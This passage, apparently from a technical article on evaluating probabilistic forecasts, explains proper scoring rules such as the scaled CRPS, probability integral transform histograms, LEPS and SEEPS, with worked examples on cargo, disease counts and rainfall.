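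The repair can also discard much of the information in a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, one natural penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The best report under this penalty is 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the forecaster's belief. The repaired score therefore depends only on whether her forecast was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same. Similarly, if the penalty is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, the best report puts all its probability on the median, and the repaired score is the absolute error of the median. Both repaired scores are proper, but not strictly proper.

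Whether this happens depends on whether different beliefs can share a best report. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate this with a variant of the CRPS that raises the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome's (0 or 1) to a power $\alpha$ other than 2. If a forecaster believes there is a 90% chance that the cargo is below some level, her best report is 75% with $\alpha=3$ and 98.8% with $\alpha=1.5$. For any $\alpha$ above 1, the evaluator could work backwards from the report to the belief, and the repaired score is strictly proper if the expected penalties are finite. For $\alpha$ of 1 or below, the best report puts all the probability at the median.

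Some scores can't be repaired because they have no best report. One is the squared error divided by the stated variance. Capping the variance restores a best report, but the repaired score is then just the squared error, which doesn't reward stating uncertainty well. The linear score, which rewards the density at the outcome without taking its logarithm, has no best report because the forecaster can always gain by concentrating more probability around her most likely value. The skill score for bridge collapses has none either if the reference forecast is certain of two collapses, because the weight on that outcome is infinite.

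## Equal penalties for proportionally equal mistakes

An evaluator can also divide a score by the uncertainty stated in the forecast. This requires no history, reference forecast or preset range, but it can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. For example, dividing the squared miss by the stated variance gives a better score to a forecaster who overstates the variance. In *Scale dependence*, the first version of their paper on local scale invariance, Bolin and Wallin (2019) found a correction that keeps honest reporting optimal. They also worked out how much invariance an evaluator can reasonably ask for.

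### Why complete invariance asks too much

The most obvious requirement is that shifting and stretching the forecast and the truth together should not change the expected penalty. Bolin and Wallin reject this requirement because a score that meets it cannot account for sharpness.

No strictly proper score can be completely invariant, as the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery shows. The ideal forecaster's daily bell curve and the climatological forecaster's wider long-run one are shifted and stretched copies of each other, and each correctly describes the outcomes it is averaged over. A completely invariant score would therefore give both forecasters the same average penalty. But a strictly proper score must give the ideal forecaster a lower expected penalty every day, because only her forecast is the true distribution for that day.

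Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept this cost. They want to test the calibration of experts who answer questions in different units, so they replace the outcome with $v$, the probability that the expert's own distribution gives to lower values. They then calculate the CRPS of a uniform forecast between 0 and 1, which is

$$\tfrac13-v+v^2.$$

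An honest expert expects a penalty of $1/6$. The lowest possible penalty is $1/12$, for an outcome at the expert's median, so an expert can lower the expected penalty by stating intervals so wide that every outcome falls near the middle. If the forecaster of the firm's profit keeps her mean but states a standard deviation of 200 million dollars instead of 20 million, her expected penalty falls from 0.167 to 0.085.

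Nane and Cooke point out this weakness but consider it minor for their purpose, because experts are rarely underconfident. In their 6,761 forecasts, the outcomes cluster at the extremes of the experts' distributions. The score also does not detect some biases. For example, an expert whose outcomes always land at $v=0.4$ gets the same score as one whose outcomes are split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, which analyses the same collection of expert studies, acknowledges both faults.

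### The weaker requirement

Bolin and Wallin ask only that a small mistake, measured relative to the true spread, should cost the same at every scale. Suppose the true distribution $Q$ has centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The forecaster gets its shape right but reports a centre of $\mu+kr_1\sigma$ and a spread of $(1+kr_2)\sigma$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ describe the kind of mistake, and $k$ is its size. Calling her report $P_k$, the extra penalty she expects for a small $k$ is

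$$S(P_k,Q)-S(Q,Q)\approx k^2\,c(\mu,\sigma).$$

There is no linear term in $k$ because the expected score is lowest at the honest report. The score is locally scale invariant if $c$ is the same for every $\mu$ and $\sigma$, though $c$ can still depend on the shape of the distribution and the kind of mistake.

For squared error, $c$ grows with $\sigma^2$. For the CRPS it grows with $\sigma$, and for the logarithmic score it doesn't change. The two variables in Bolin and Wallin's example have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. These are the extra penalties for stating a mean one true standard deviation too high.

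| Score | Spread 0.1 | Spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.027 | 0.271 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose one model makes this mistake on the first variable and gets the second exactly right. Another model gets the first right and puts the mean of the second half a standard deviation too high. The first model's mistake is twice as large relative to the spread, but its total extra CRPS is 0.027, compared with 0.070 for the second model. Under the logarithmic score, the first model has the larger extra penalty, 0.5 compared with 0.125.

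### Deriving the scaled CRPS

The logarithmic score penalizes proportionally equal mistakes equally, but it needs a forecast density. The CRPS works with samples and is less sensitive to outliers, so Bolin and Wallin looked for a version of it with the same property.

A natural idea is to divide the CRPS by the value that the forecast itself implies. A forecaster who reports $P$ is claiming that her CRPS will average $e(P)$, half the average distance between two independent draws from $P$. The ratio of the actual to the claimed penalty has no unit, but it is improper. If the truth is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and she reports the right mean with standard deviation $s$, her expected ratio is

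$$\sqrt{2\left(1+\frac1{s^2}\right)}-1.$$

This is 1 for the honest report and falls towards $\sqrt2-1=0.414$ as $s$ grows. Adding the logarithm of $e(P)$ restores the penalty for a wide report.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected CRPS | CRPS claimed by the forecast, $e(P)$ | Ratio | Ratio plus $\ln e(P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.282 | 2.16 | 0.90 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
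| 2 | 0.656 | 1.128 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.377 | 5.642 | 0.42 | 2.15 |

The same correction works for any proper penalty $S$ that is always positive. Let $e(P)=S(P,P)$, and define the new penalty as $S(P,y)/e(P)+\ln e(P)$. If the forecaster believes $Q$, then

$$\frac{S(P,Q)}{e(P)}+\ln e(P)\;\ge\;\frac{e(Q)}{e(P)}+\ln e(P)\;\ge\;1+\ln e(Q).$$

The first step holds because $S$ is proper, so $S(P,Q)$ is at least $S(Q,Q)=e(Q)$. The second holds because $a/x+\ln x$ is smallest at $x=a$. The right-hand side is her expected score from reporting $Q$, so she can't do better than to report honestly. If $S$ is strictly proper, so is the new score.

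Applied to the CRPS, this gives the scaled CRPS, apart from a constant and a factor of 2. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast,

$$SCRPS(P,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert}+\frac12\ln\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert.$$

The first term compares the average distance from a forecast draw to the outcome with the average distance between two draws. The second adds 0.35 each time the stated spread doubles. Bolin and Wallin stress that both averages are easy to estimate from simulated draws, so a forecaster who can't write down a density can still use the score.

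When the squared miss is divided by the stated variance, the same correction adds the logarithm of the variance. The forecaster of the profit then expects a score of $400/s^2+\ln s^2$, which is lowest when she states her true standard deviation, $s=20$. The corrected score is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is proper.

Changing the unit multiplies both distances in the scaled CRPS by the same factor, so only the logarithmic term changes. Converting from tonnes to millions of tonnes subtracts 6.9 from every forecaster's score, so the differences between scores stay the same.

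The scaled CRPS also largely equalizes the weight given to hard and easy questions. These are the forecaster's expected extra penalties if she gets the median right at three ports but states twice the true standard deviation of log cargo.

| Score | First port (median 2 million tonnes, true $s=0.5$) | Second port (median 2 million tonnes, true $s=0.05$) | Jetty (median 20,000 tonnes, true $s=0.5$) |
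|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, in tonnes | 132,000 | 9,200 | 1,320 |
| CRPS on a log scale | 0.046 | 0.0046 | 0.046 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On the log scale, the mistake at the first port counts ten times as much as the one at the second. The scaled CRPS reduces the ratio to 1.6. The ratio doesn't reach 1 because the requirement of equal penalties applies only to distributions of the same shape, and cargo at the first port is much more skewed than at the second. Scoring the logarithm of the cargo with the scaled CRPS gives 0.14 at all three ports.

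### Does it pick better models?

If a single model produces all the forecasts, unequal weights can also waste evidence. Bolin and Wallin show this with a simulated series that behaves roughly like financial returns:

$$X_t=0.95X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_t=e^{X_t}\eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are normal with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The factor $e^{X_t}$ is the day's volatility. The models could see it, so the only thing they could get wrong was the standard deviation of $\eta_t$. Bolin and Wallin generated 500 series of 600 points and counted how often the correct value of 1 had a better average score than values somewhat above and below it. The CRPS picked the correct model considerably less often than the logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS did.

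A calm day contains as much information about $\eta_t$ as a volatile one. But the expected CRPS is proportional to the volatility, so in the long run the most volatile tenth of days contributes over 60% of the total, and the calmer half contributes about 5%. The logarithmic score weights every day equally, and with competing models at 0.9 and 1.1 it should identify the correct model in about 92% of series. All three scores are proper, so each would almost always identify the correct model if the series were long enough.

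In a second simulation, Bolin and Wallin generated a smoothly varying quantity at 100 or 200 random locations in a square and predicted its value at each location from its values at the others. The CRPS, which gives isolated locations the most weight, again identified the correct model less often than the logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS.

Their real data are daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, which they modelled from features such as nearby schools, shops and public transport. Removing the roughly 20 streets with the highest expected counts halves the average CRPS but changes the average scaled CRPS much less. The definition of local scale invariance doesn't cover these counts, because a model of whole numbers can't be rescaled by an arbitrary factor, but the weighting problem is the same.

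The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two flawed forecasters, even with unlimited data. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) simulates a million outcomes from exponential distributions whose mean varies from one outcome to the next. A "climatological" forecaster always forecasts the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" multiplies each true mean by 1.8. For one setting of the simulation, the expected extra penalties compared with an ideal forecaster are as follows.

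| Forecaster | Extra CRPS | Extra scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| Extremist | 0.152 | 0.135 |

The extremist makes the same proportional mistake every time, but the CRPS penalizes that mistake most when the mean is large. Neither ranking is wrong. In a separate test with 1,000 outcomes per data set, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found that the scaled CRPS distinguished the extremist from the ideal forecaster better than the CRPS did, and that its advantage grew as the means became more variable.

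### Forecasts with almost no spread

The scaled CRPS divides by the stated spread, which can be tiny for rare events. Suppose a forecaster in a country with very safe bridges predicts the number of collapses with a Poisson distribution of mean 0.01. Her penalty is −1.5 if no bridge collapses and 48.0 if one does. If one does, a rival who stated a mean of 0.02 gets 23.4 and beats her by 24.7, although the two forecasts are nearly the same. She would need about 180 questions to recover this if she gained 0.14 on each, which is the average increase in penalty from doubling the spread of a bell curve. Under the logarithmic score, the rival's lead would be 0.68.

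Her honest forecast still has the best expected score, since the scaled CRPS is strictly proper. But its penalty for a surprise grows in inverse proportion to the probability she gave it, while the logarithmic score's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the inverse probability. If a few hundred questions include several rare counts, the average score could depend almost entirely on whether one of the rare events happened.

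A forecast with no spread at all has no scaled CRPS, because the formula divides by zero. Ana and Ben, who each submitted single numbers, can't take part. A weather forecast made of many simulation runs has the same problem if every run predicts a dry day. For such cases, Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a positive constant $\gamma$ to the spread. Writing $D$ for $\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert$, the penalty becomes

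$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert-D}{D+\gamma}+\frac12\ln(D+\gamma),$$

which is still proper. If $D$ is much larger than $\gamma$, this is the scaled CRPS minus 1. If $D$ is much smaller, it is approximately the ordinary CRPS divided by $\gamma$, plus a constant. With $\gamma=1$, a collapse costs the bridge forecaster 0.96 more than a quiet year, compared with 49.5 more without the constant. With $\gamma=0.1$, it costs 8.2 more.

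So $\gamma$ is a scaling factor for the questions with the least uncertainty, and it has a unit. As with the offset on a log scale, the evaluator has to choose it for each type of quantity before seeing the outcomes. Bolin and Wallin leave how to choose it to future research.

### What the number means

Bosse and colleagues considered the scaled CRPS for epidemic forecasts but preferred a log scale, partly because the scaled CRPS isn't a relative error and has no simple interpretation. A port manager can interpret an expected CRPS of 626,000 tonnes or a log-scale error of about 28%. The honest forecaster's expected scaled CRPS for the same cargo is 8.0 in tonnes, 1.1 in millions of tonnes, and negative in billions. As with the logarithmic score, only differences between forecasters' scores on the same questions are meaningful.

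Bolin and Wallin recommend splitting each score into the penalty expected if the forecast is correct and the remainder. For the scaled CRPS, the remainder is $\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert/\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert-1$, which has no unit and averages zero for an honest forecaster whose beliefs are correct. In the volatility simulation, its distribution was the same on calm and wild days, while the CRPS remainder varied more on wild days. A plot of the scaled CRPS remainders can therefore show where a model fits badly. The remainder can't replace the score, because a forecaster could lower it by overstating her uncertainty.

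*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) similarly treats the scaled CRPS as a single measure of overall performance that needs separate calibration checks.

### When each unit is a person

The case for equal weights depends on the quantities. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues defend equal weights for extreme rainfall. Places with heavier storms have built larger drains, so a forecast that is wrong by a given proportion may do as much harm there as in places with lighter storms.

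That argument fails for cases of a disease, as Bolin and Wallin acknowledge with their example of counties of different sizes. Suppose a large county has a hundred times the population of a small one, and the true standard deviations are 1,000 cases and 10 cases. The first model's forecast is centred 1,000 cases too high in the large county and is perfect in the small one. The second model's forecast is perfect in the large county and centred 15 cases too high in the small one. The scaled CRPS ranks the first model higher, with an extra penalty of 0.24 against 0.52. The ordinary CRPS ranks the second higher, with an extra penalty of 6 cases against 271, and this is the better ranking for allocating hospital beds.

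*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* favors scoring absolute errors for COVID-19, arguing that a score should direct attention to the places and times that matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that early warnings also matter, and absolute errors barely reward them. Both arguments are about how useful a forecast is, so mathematics can't settle the disagreement. Bolin and Wallin leave the choice to the person evaluating the forecasts.

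The choice isn't limited to these two extremes. The CRPS and the scaled CRPS belong to a larger family of proper scores that Bolin and Wallin derive, in which the evaluator chooses how quickly the charge for stated spread grows. If the charge grows with the square root of the spread, the penalty simplifies to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert}}.$$

Under this score, the penalty for a proportional mistake grows with the square root of $\sigma$, so the large county counts ten times as much as the small one, rather than a hundred times as much or the same amount. But the score again depends on the unit, so it suits counties better than a mix of quantities measured in tonnes and numbers of bridges.

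An evaluator whose questions have different units can instead use the scaled CRPS and multiply each question's penalty by a weight, such as the county's population. This doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest if the weights are fixed in advance. With population weights, the model that is off by 1,000 cases in the large county gets an extra penalty of 24, and the model that is off by 15 cases in the small county gets 0.52.

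## The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces an outcome $y$ with $F(y)$, the probability that a distribution gives to values no higher than $y$. This is the outcome's percentile, which has no unit. If this year's cargo is at the 61st percentile of some distribution, it is there whether the port counts in tonnes or kilotonnes, and an evaluator can compare it with the percentile of a count of bridges or a profit.

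An evaluator can test a forecaster's calibration by transforming each outcome with the forecaster's own distribution, but this test makes a poor score. The evaluator can instead use a fixed reference distribution, such as the port's past record, to put both forecast and outcome on the same scale. A score on that scale can be proper.

### The outcome's place in the forecaster's own distribution

The forecaster's distributions place a cargo of 2.3 million tonnes at 0.61 and a loss of 10 million dollars at 0.23. Neither number means much alone. But if her distribution $F$ is right, continuous and strictly increasing, the PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any $u$ in that range,

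$$\Pr(F(Y)\le u)=\Pr(Y\le F^{-1}(u))=F(F^{-1}(u))=u.$$

The first step rewrites the event in terms of $Y$, and the second uses the assumption that $Y$ follows $F$. The result doesn't depend on the shape of $F$, so the lognormal cargo forecast and the normal profit forecast both give uniform values, and an evaluator can put hundreds of unrelated questions into one histogram. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. For a calibrated forecaster, the bars should be about equally tall.

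If the true distribution is $Q$ instead, the share of outcomes with a PIT value up to $u$ is $Q(F^{-1}(u))$, and the histogram of PIT values shows what kind of mistake the forecaster makes. These are the shares for a quantity that follows a bell curve.

| What she reports | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the true standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
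| Twice the true standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| A mean half a standard deviation too low | 4% | 18% | 22% | Slope |

Weather services use a similar tool, the rank histogram. They run a model many times, sort the results and record where the observation ranks among them. In the abstract of *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill warns against reading these histograms uncritically. A U shape usually suggests too little spread, but it can have other causes. For example, if a forecaster always states the right spread but puts the mean one standard deviation too high half the time and one too low the other half, 20% of the PIT values fall in each outer tenth of the range. Widening her forecasts would flatten the histogram but leave the errors in the mean uncorrected.

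An evaluator can also use a PIT histogram to correct later forecasts. If 26% of past outcomes fell below the forecaster's 10% quantiles, the evaluator can relabel her next 10% quantile as a 26% quantile, and adjust the other levels in the same way. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) applies this idea by passing each forecast's cumulative probabilities through the distribution of PIT values. Relabelling doesn't depend on units, so errors on cargo can inform a correction to profit forecasts, provided that the forecaster makes the same kind of mistake on both.

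### Counts and intervals

The proof fails for counts. The forecaster's cumulative probabilities for bridge collapses are 0.135 for none, 0.406 for up to one, 0.677 for up to two and 0.857 for up to three. Her PIT value cannot be below 0.135, so the first bar of the histogram would stay empty even if her belief were exactly right.

The standard remedy adds a random draw. If three bridges collapse, the evaluator picks a number at random between 0.677 and 0.857. In general, with $V$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the randomised PIT is

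$$F(y-1)+V\,[F(y)-F(y-1)].$$

The steps from each count to the next cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. If she is right, the outcome falls in each step with a probability equal to the step's length, and the draw spreads the value evenly within that step, so the result is uniform. The same method works for rainfall or a port that may never open. If the outcome is zero, the evaluator draws a number between 0 and the probability she gave to zero. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) uses a unified version of the PIT, so the same kind of histogram works for different types of rainfall forecast.

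Interval coverage is a cruder form of the same test. A central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so coverage is the total area of the middle 18 bars in a 20-bar PIT histogram. The language models in QuantSightBench failed this test. Coverage ignores whether misses fall above or below the interval, so a forecaster whose 90% intervals miss 10% of outcomes, all of them above the upper end, has perfect coverage despite a clear bias.

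Random variation is also large. With 100 independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Questions are often not independent, because one epidemic wave or recession can shift many outcomes in the same direction. For this reason, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* advises against formal tests of uniformity in most applied work.

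### Passing the test without being right

A flat PIT histogram requires only that the forecaster's mistakes average out. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster, who issues the long-run distribution every day, produces a flat histogram, just as the ideal forecaster does. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the whole difference between two forecasters with flat histograms to the information behind their forecasts, which the PIT doesn't measure.

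The simulation also includes Hamill's forecaster, who is wrong every day. He passes the task at random to one of three students. The true distribution has a standard deviation of 1. One student puts the mean half a unit too high, another puts it half a unit too low, and the third gets the mean right but states a standard deviation of 1.3. The share of outcomes in the lowest tenth of the forecast is 21.7% for the first student, 3.7% for the second and 4.8% for the third, an average of 10.1%. The cumulative share of PIT values is never more than 0.32 percentage points from where it should be, which is less than the error of about 0.5 points that chance alone would produce near the middle with 10,000 forecasts.

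An "unfocused" forecaster passes too. He knows the true distribution but gives half his probability to a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random. Gneiting and colleagues averaged the following results over 10,000 days.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
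| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The proper scores distinguish all four. Simple methods can also pass the PIT check on real data. Gneiting and colleagues tested a naive forecast of wind speed at a power site in the US Pacific Northwest. It formed a distribution by adding to the latest reading each of the 19 most recent errors from using the latest reading as the forecast. Over 5,136 forecasts, its 50% intervals covered 50.9% of outcomes and its 90% intervals covered 89.2%.

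A forecaster who knows that coverage is being tested can often outrank an honest one. Suppose an organiser asks for ten 90% intervals and rewards coverage close to 90%. The forecaster submits nine intervals that run from minus a trillion to plus a trillion, and a tenth that runs from 2,000,000 to 2,000,001 tonnes. She is almost certain to get exactly nine right. An honest, calibrated forecaster does so only 39% of the time, so the organiser will usually rank the honest forecaster level with her or lower. Under the interval score, the one-tonne interval alone has an expected penalty of about 17 million tonnes, against 5 million for an honest interval, and the nine wide intervals have far larger penalties.

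Checking the whole histogram doesn't prevent this, because a forecaster can make hers as flat as a perfect forecaster's without knowing anything about ports or bridges. For each question, she draws a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, gives probability $u$ to an impossibly low value and gives the rest to an impossibly high one. The outcome always falls between the two, so the PIT value is $u$. A score computed only from PIT values is completely scale invariant, and Bolin and Wallin's objection that such scores disregard sharpness fully applies to it.

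### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which rules out the trillion-wide intervals and the climatological forecaster. However, this principle is incomplete as a rule for ranking people, because a flat histogram is too weak a condition for calibration.

An example from the same paper, adapted to the two ports, shows why. Both ports have a median of 2 million tonnes, and the true standard deviations of log cargo are 0.5 and 0.05. For each port, a rival forecaster submits an even mixture of two normal distributions for log cargo, both centred on the correct median. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1 for the first port, and 0.25 and 0.05 for the second. The mixtures have overall standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.18, so the rival is overconfident about the first port and underconfident about the second. Pooled over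 the two ports, his PIT values are exactly uniform, and his average variance is 0.081, compared with 0.126 for the ideal forecaster. An evaluator who chose the sharpest forecaster among those with flat PIT histograms would therefore choose the rival.

Separate histograms for each port would reveal this forecaster's errors, just as separate histograms for each student would reveal those of Hamill's forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that, under sufficiently strict forms of calibration, the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one. They proved a limited version for forecasters who always issue the same distribution. If such a forecaster is calibrated, the variance of that distribution can't be below the average true variance. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) also proves a weak form of the conjecture.

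When the quantities have different units or scales, the evaluator would also have to rescale the forecasts' widths before comparing sharpness. The PIT is best used on separate groups of questions to find out what is wrong with a set of forecasts, but ranking the forecasters requires a proper score.

### Percentiles of a fixed reference

Instead of the forecaster's own distribution, the evaluator can use a reference distribution $G$, chosen in advance, and convert both the forecast $x$ and the outcome $y$. Meteorologists call the absolute difference the linear error in probability space, or LEPS:

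$$\lvert G(x)-G(y)\rvert.$$

Jolliffe (2003), in *Linear error in probability space (LEPS)*, explains the idea with two temperature forecasts. One is for 7°C above average on a day that turns out 5°C above, and the other is for 1°C above average on a day that turns out 1°C below. Both miss by two degrees, but the first correctly predicted an extreme day, and LEPS gives it the lower penalty. Nurmi (2004) gives a similar example, in which the penalty for a two-unit miss is about 0.2 near the median of the climate and about 0.05 in its upper tail.

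For Ana and Ben, suppose the references are lognormal for cargo (median 1.8 million tonnes, standard deviation 0.6 in logs), Poisson with mean 2.5 for bridges, and normal for profit (mean 0, standard deviation 30 million dollars).

| | Outcome's percentile | Ana's percentile | Ben's percentile | Ana's penalty | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
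| Bridges | 0.758 | 0.082 | 0.544 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Profit | 0.369 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | | 0.36 | 0.12 |

As with the logarithm, the forecaster still does best to report honestly, because $G$ is increasing and fixed in advance. LEPS is the quantile score at the median, measured on the scale $G$, so her best single-number forecast is her median. For full distributions, the evaluator can compute the CRPS on the percentile scale, which gives most weight to the values where the quantity has often fallen. This score is strictly proper if $G$ is strictly increasing over all the values she thinks possible.

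The transform also gives questions a natural common weight. A forecaster who believes the reference and reports it has an expected CRPS of 1/6 on every continuous quantity, whatever its size or past volatility. The weights can differ for a forecaster who knows more. If the second port's reference still reflects the years before its long contracts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs, the honest forecaster expects a CRPS of only about 0.022, so the question counts less than a seventh as much as it would for a forecaster who believed the reference.

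### Scores that treat every constant forecast alike

Under LEPS, the expected penalty for always issuing the same forecast depends on the value chosen. If outcomes follow the reference distribution, the expected penalty is 0.25 for always forecasting the median and nearly 0.5 for always forecasting an extreme. Many meteorologists disliked this. Allan Murphy and Lev Gandin argued in 1992 that such scores encourage forecasters to predict near-normal conditions too often. They called for equitable scores, under which every constant forecast has the same expected penalty when outcomes follow the climatological distribution.

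A revised LEPS from 1996 has this property. Write $a=G(x)$ for the forecast's percentile and $b=G(y)$ for the outcome's. As a penalty, the revised score is equivalent to

$$\begin{cases} b^2-a^2 & \text{if } a<b,\\ (1-b)^2-(1-a)^2 & \text{if } a\ge b,\end{cases}$$

and every constant forecast expects exactly 1/3.

Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, work out which forecasts such scores reward. For the revised LEPS, the argument is short. Raising $a$ slightly lowers the penalty at the rate $2a$ if the outcome is higher than the forecast, and raises it at the rate $2(1-a)$ if the outcome is lower. The forecaster gives these events probabilities $1-F(x)$ and $F(x)$, so the slope of her expected penalty is

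$$-2a\,(1-F(x))+2(1-a)\,F(x)=2\,(F(x)-G(x)).$$

The quantile score had the slope $2(F(q)-\tau)$ with $\tau$ fixed, but here the reference's cumulative probability at $q$ replaces $\tau$. The best report is a crossing point, where her cumulative distribution passes from below the reference's to above it. For the cargo, that is 3.39 million tonnes, although her median is 2 million and she thinks there is only a 15% chance of more than 3.39 million. She reports a high number because her distribution is a little higher than the reference and only slightly narrower.

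The diagonal score, which Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the idea to full distributions. For each level $\alpha$, it takes the reference's $\alpha$-quantile as a threshold. The forecast counts as a warning if its probability of exceeding the threshold is above the usual $1-\alpha$. The penalty is $\alpha$ for a missed event and $1-\alpha$ for a false alarm, and the score averages these penalties over all levels. At the 95% level, the cargo threshold is 4.83 million tonnes. The forecaster gives a 3.9% chance of exceeding it, below the usual 5%, so her forecast does not count as a warning. At the 50% level, the threshold is 1.8 million tonnes. She gives a 58% chance of exceeding it, above the usual 50%, so her forecast counts as a warning.

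Each of these penalties is lowest in expectation for an honest forecast, so the diagonal score is proper. Taggart and Loveday prove that it isn't strictly proper. Because the score is equitable, every report has the same expected penalty if the forecaster's belief equals the reference. The problem extends to other beliefs, because the only feature of her forecast that affects the score is whether each quantile is above or below the reference's. In their example, daily maximum temperatures at a place average 20°C with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster believes in a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 4. Her distribution crosses the climate's at 33.3°C. Any bell curve narrower than the climate's that crosses at the same point has the same expected score, including one with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 1, and one with a mean of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 9.

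Some other equitable scores for probabilities aren't proper. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has scored its seasonal outlooks, which divide the probability among low, middle and high categories, by averaging an equitable category score over the stated probabilities. Taggart and Loveday, who work there, show that a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 5%, 65% and 30% gets the best expected score by giving the high category 100%.

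### SEEPS and rainfall

The most widely used equitable score for rainfall is the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), which Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson introduced in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* (numerical weather prediction) in 2010. They liked how LEPS limits the influence of extreme rain but didn't see how to make the continuous version work with dry days. SEEPS therefore classifies each forecast and each observation as dry, light rain or heavy rain. Dry means at most 0.2 mm in 24 hours. The boundary between light and heavy rain is set for each place and month so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain.

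The penalties depend on how common each category is. Where 80% of days are dry, the penalty is 10 for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls, and 1.2 for forecasting heavy rain on a dry day. Where 30% of days are dry, the penalties for the same mistakes are 2.9 and 2.3. Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 40% to dry, 50% to light rain and 10% to heavy rain. The SEEPS formula gives the following expected penalties.

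| Share of dry days in the climate | She forecasts dry | She forecasts light | She forecasts heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **0.64** | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | **0.73** |

The forecaster's probabilities are the same in all three climates, but the best forecast is dry in the wet climate and heavy rain in the dry one.

Because the boundary for heavy rain also moves with the climate, Taggart and Loveday run a second comparison in millimetres. A weather system crosses nine places, and at each one the forecaster expects a 65% chance of rain, with a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. Under the revised LEPS, her best single forecast is 0 mm in the wettest place and 11.6 mm in the driest, where she thinks there is about a 1% chance of more rain than that. Under SEEPS, she should forecast heavy rain, above roughly 6 mm, in places where it rains on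 at most 40% of days, and a dry day where it rains on 70% or more.

Rodwell and colleagues say SEEPS discourages hedging and encourages forecasts whose overall distribution matches that of the observations. They use "hedging" to mean relabelling a system's forecasts after the fact, say from light to heavy, and show that this rarely improves its score. Taggart and Loveday accept this but point out that it doesn't address what a forecaster should report beforehand. They test the claim about matching distributions by simulating calibrated forecasters of a bell-shaped quantity with a standard deviation of 3. When the forecaster can predict most of the variation, her forecasts have a standard deviation of 2.7 if she forecasts the mean and 4.9 if she forecasts the crossing point. When she can predict little, the figures are 1.3 and 12.7. The means vary too little and the crossing points too much,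 but for single-number forecasts the spread of the means is closer to that of the observations in both cases.

A crossing point can still be useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed it into a forecast product, which Ben Bouallegue (2024), in *Forecasting extreme events with the crossing-point forecast*, presents as a tool for extremes. Someone deciding whether to issue a flood alert may well want to know the most unusual amount of rain that is still more likely than normal. But a map of SEEPS-optimal forecasts looks like a map of expected rain, and a reader needs to know the local climate at every point to interpret it.

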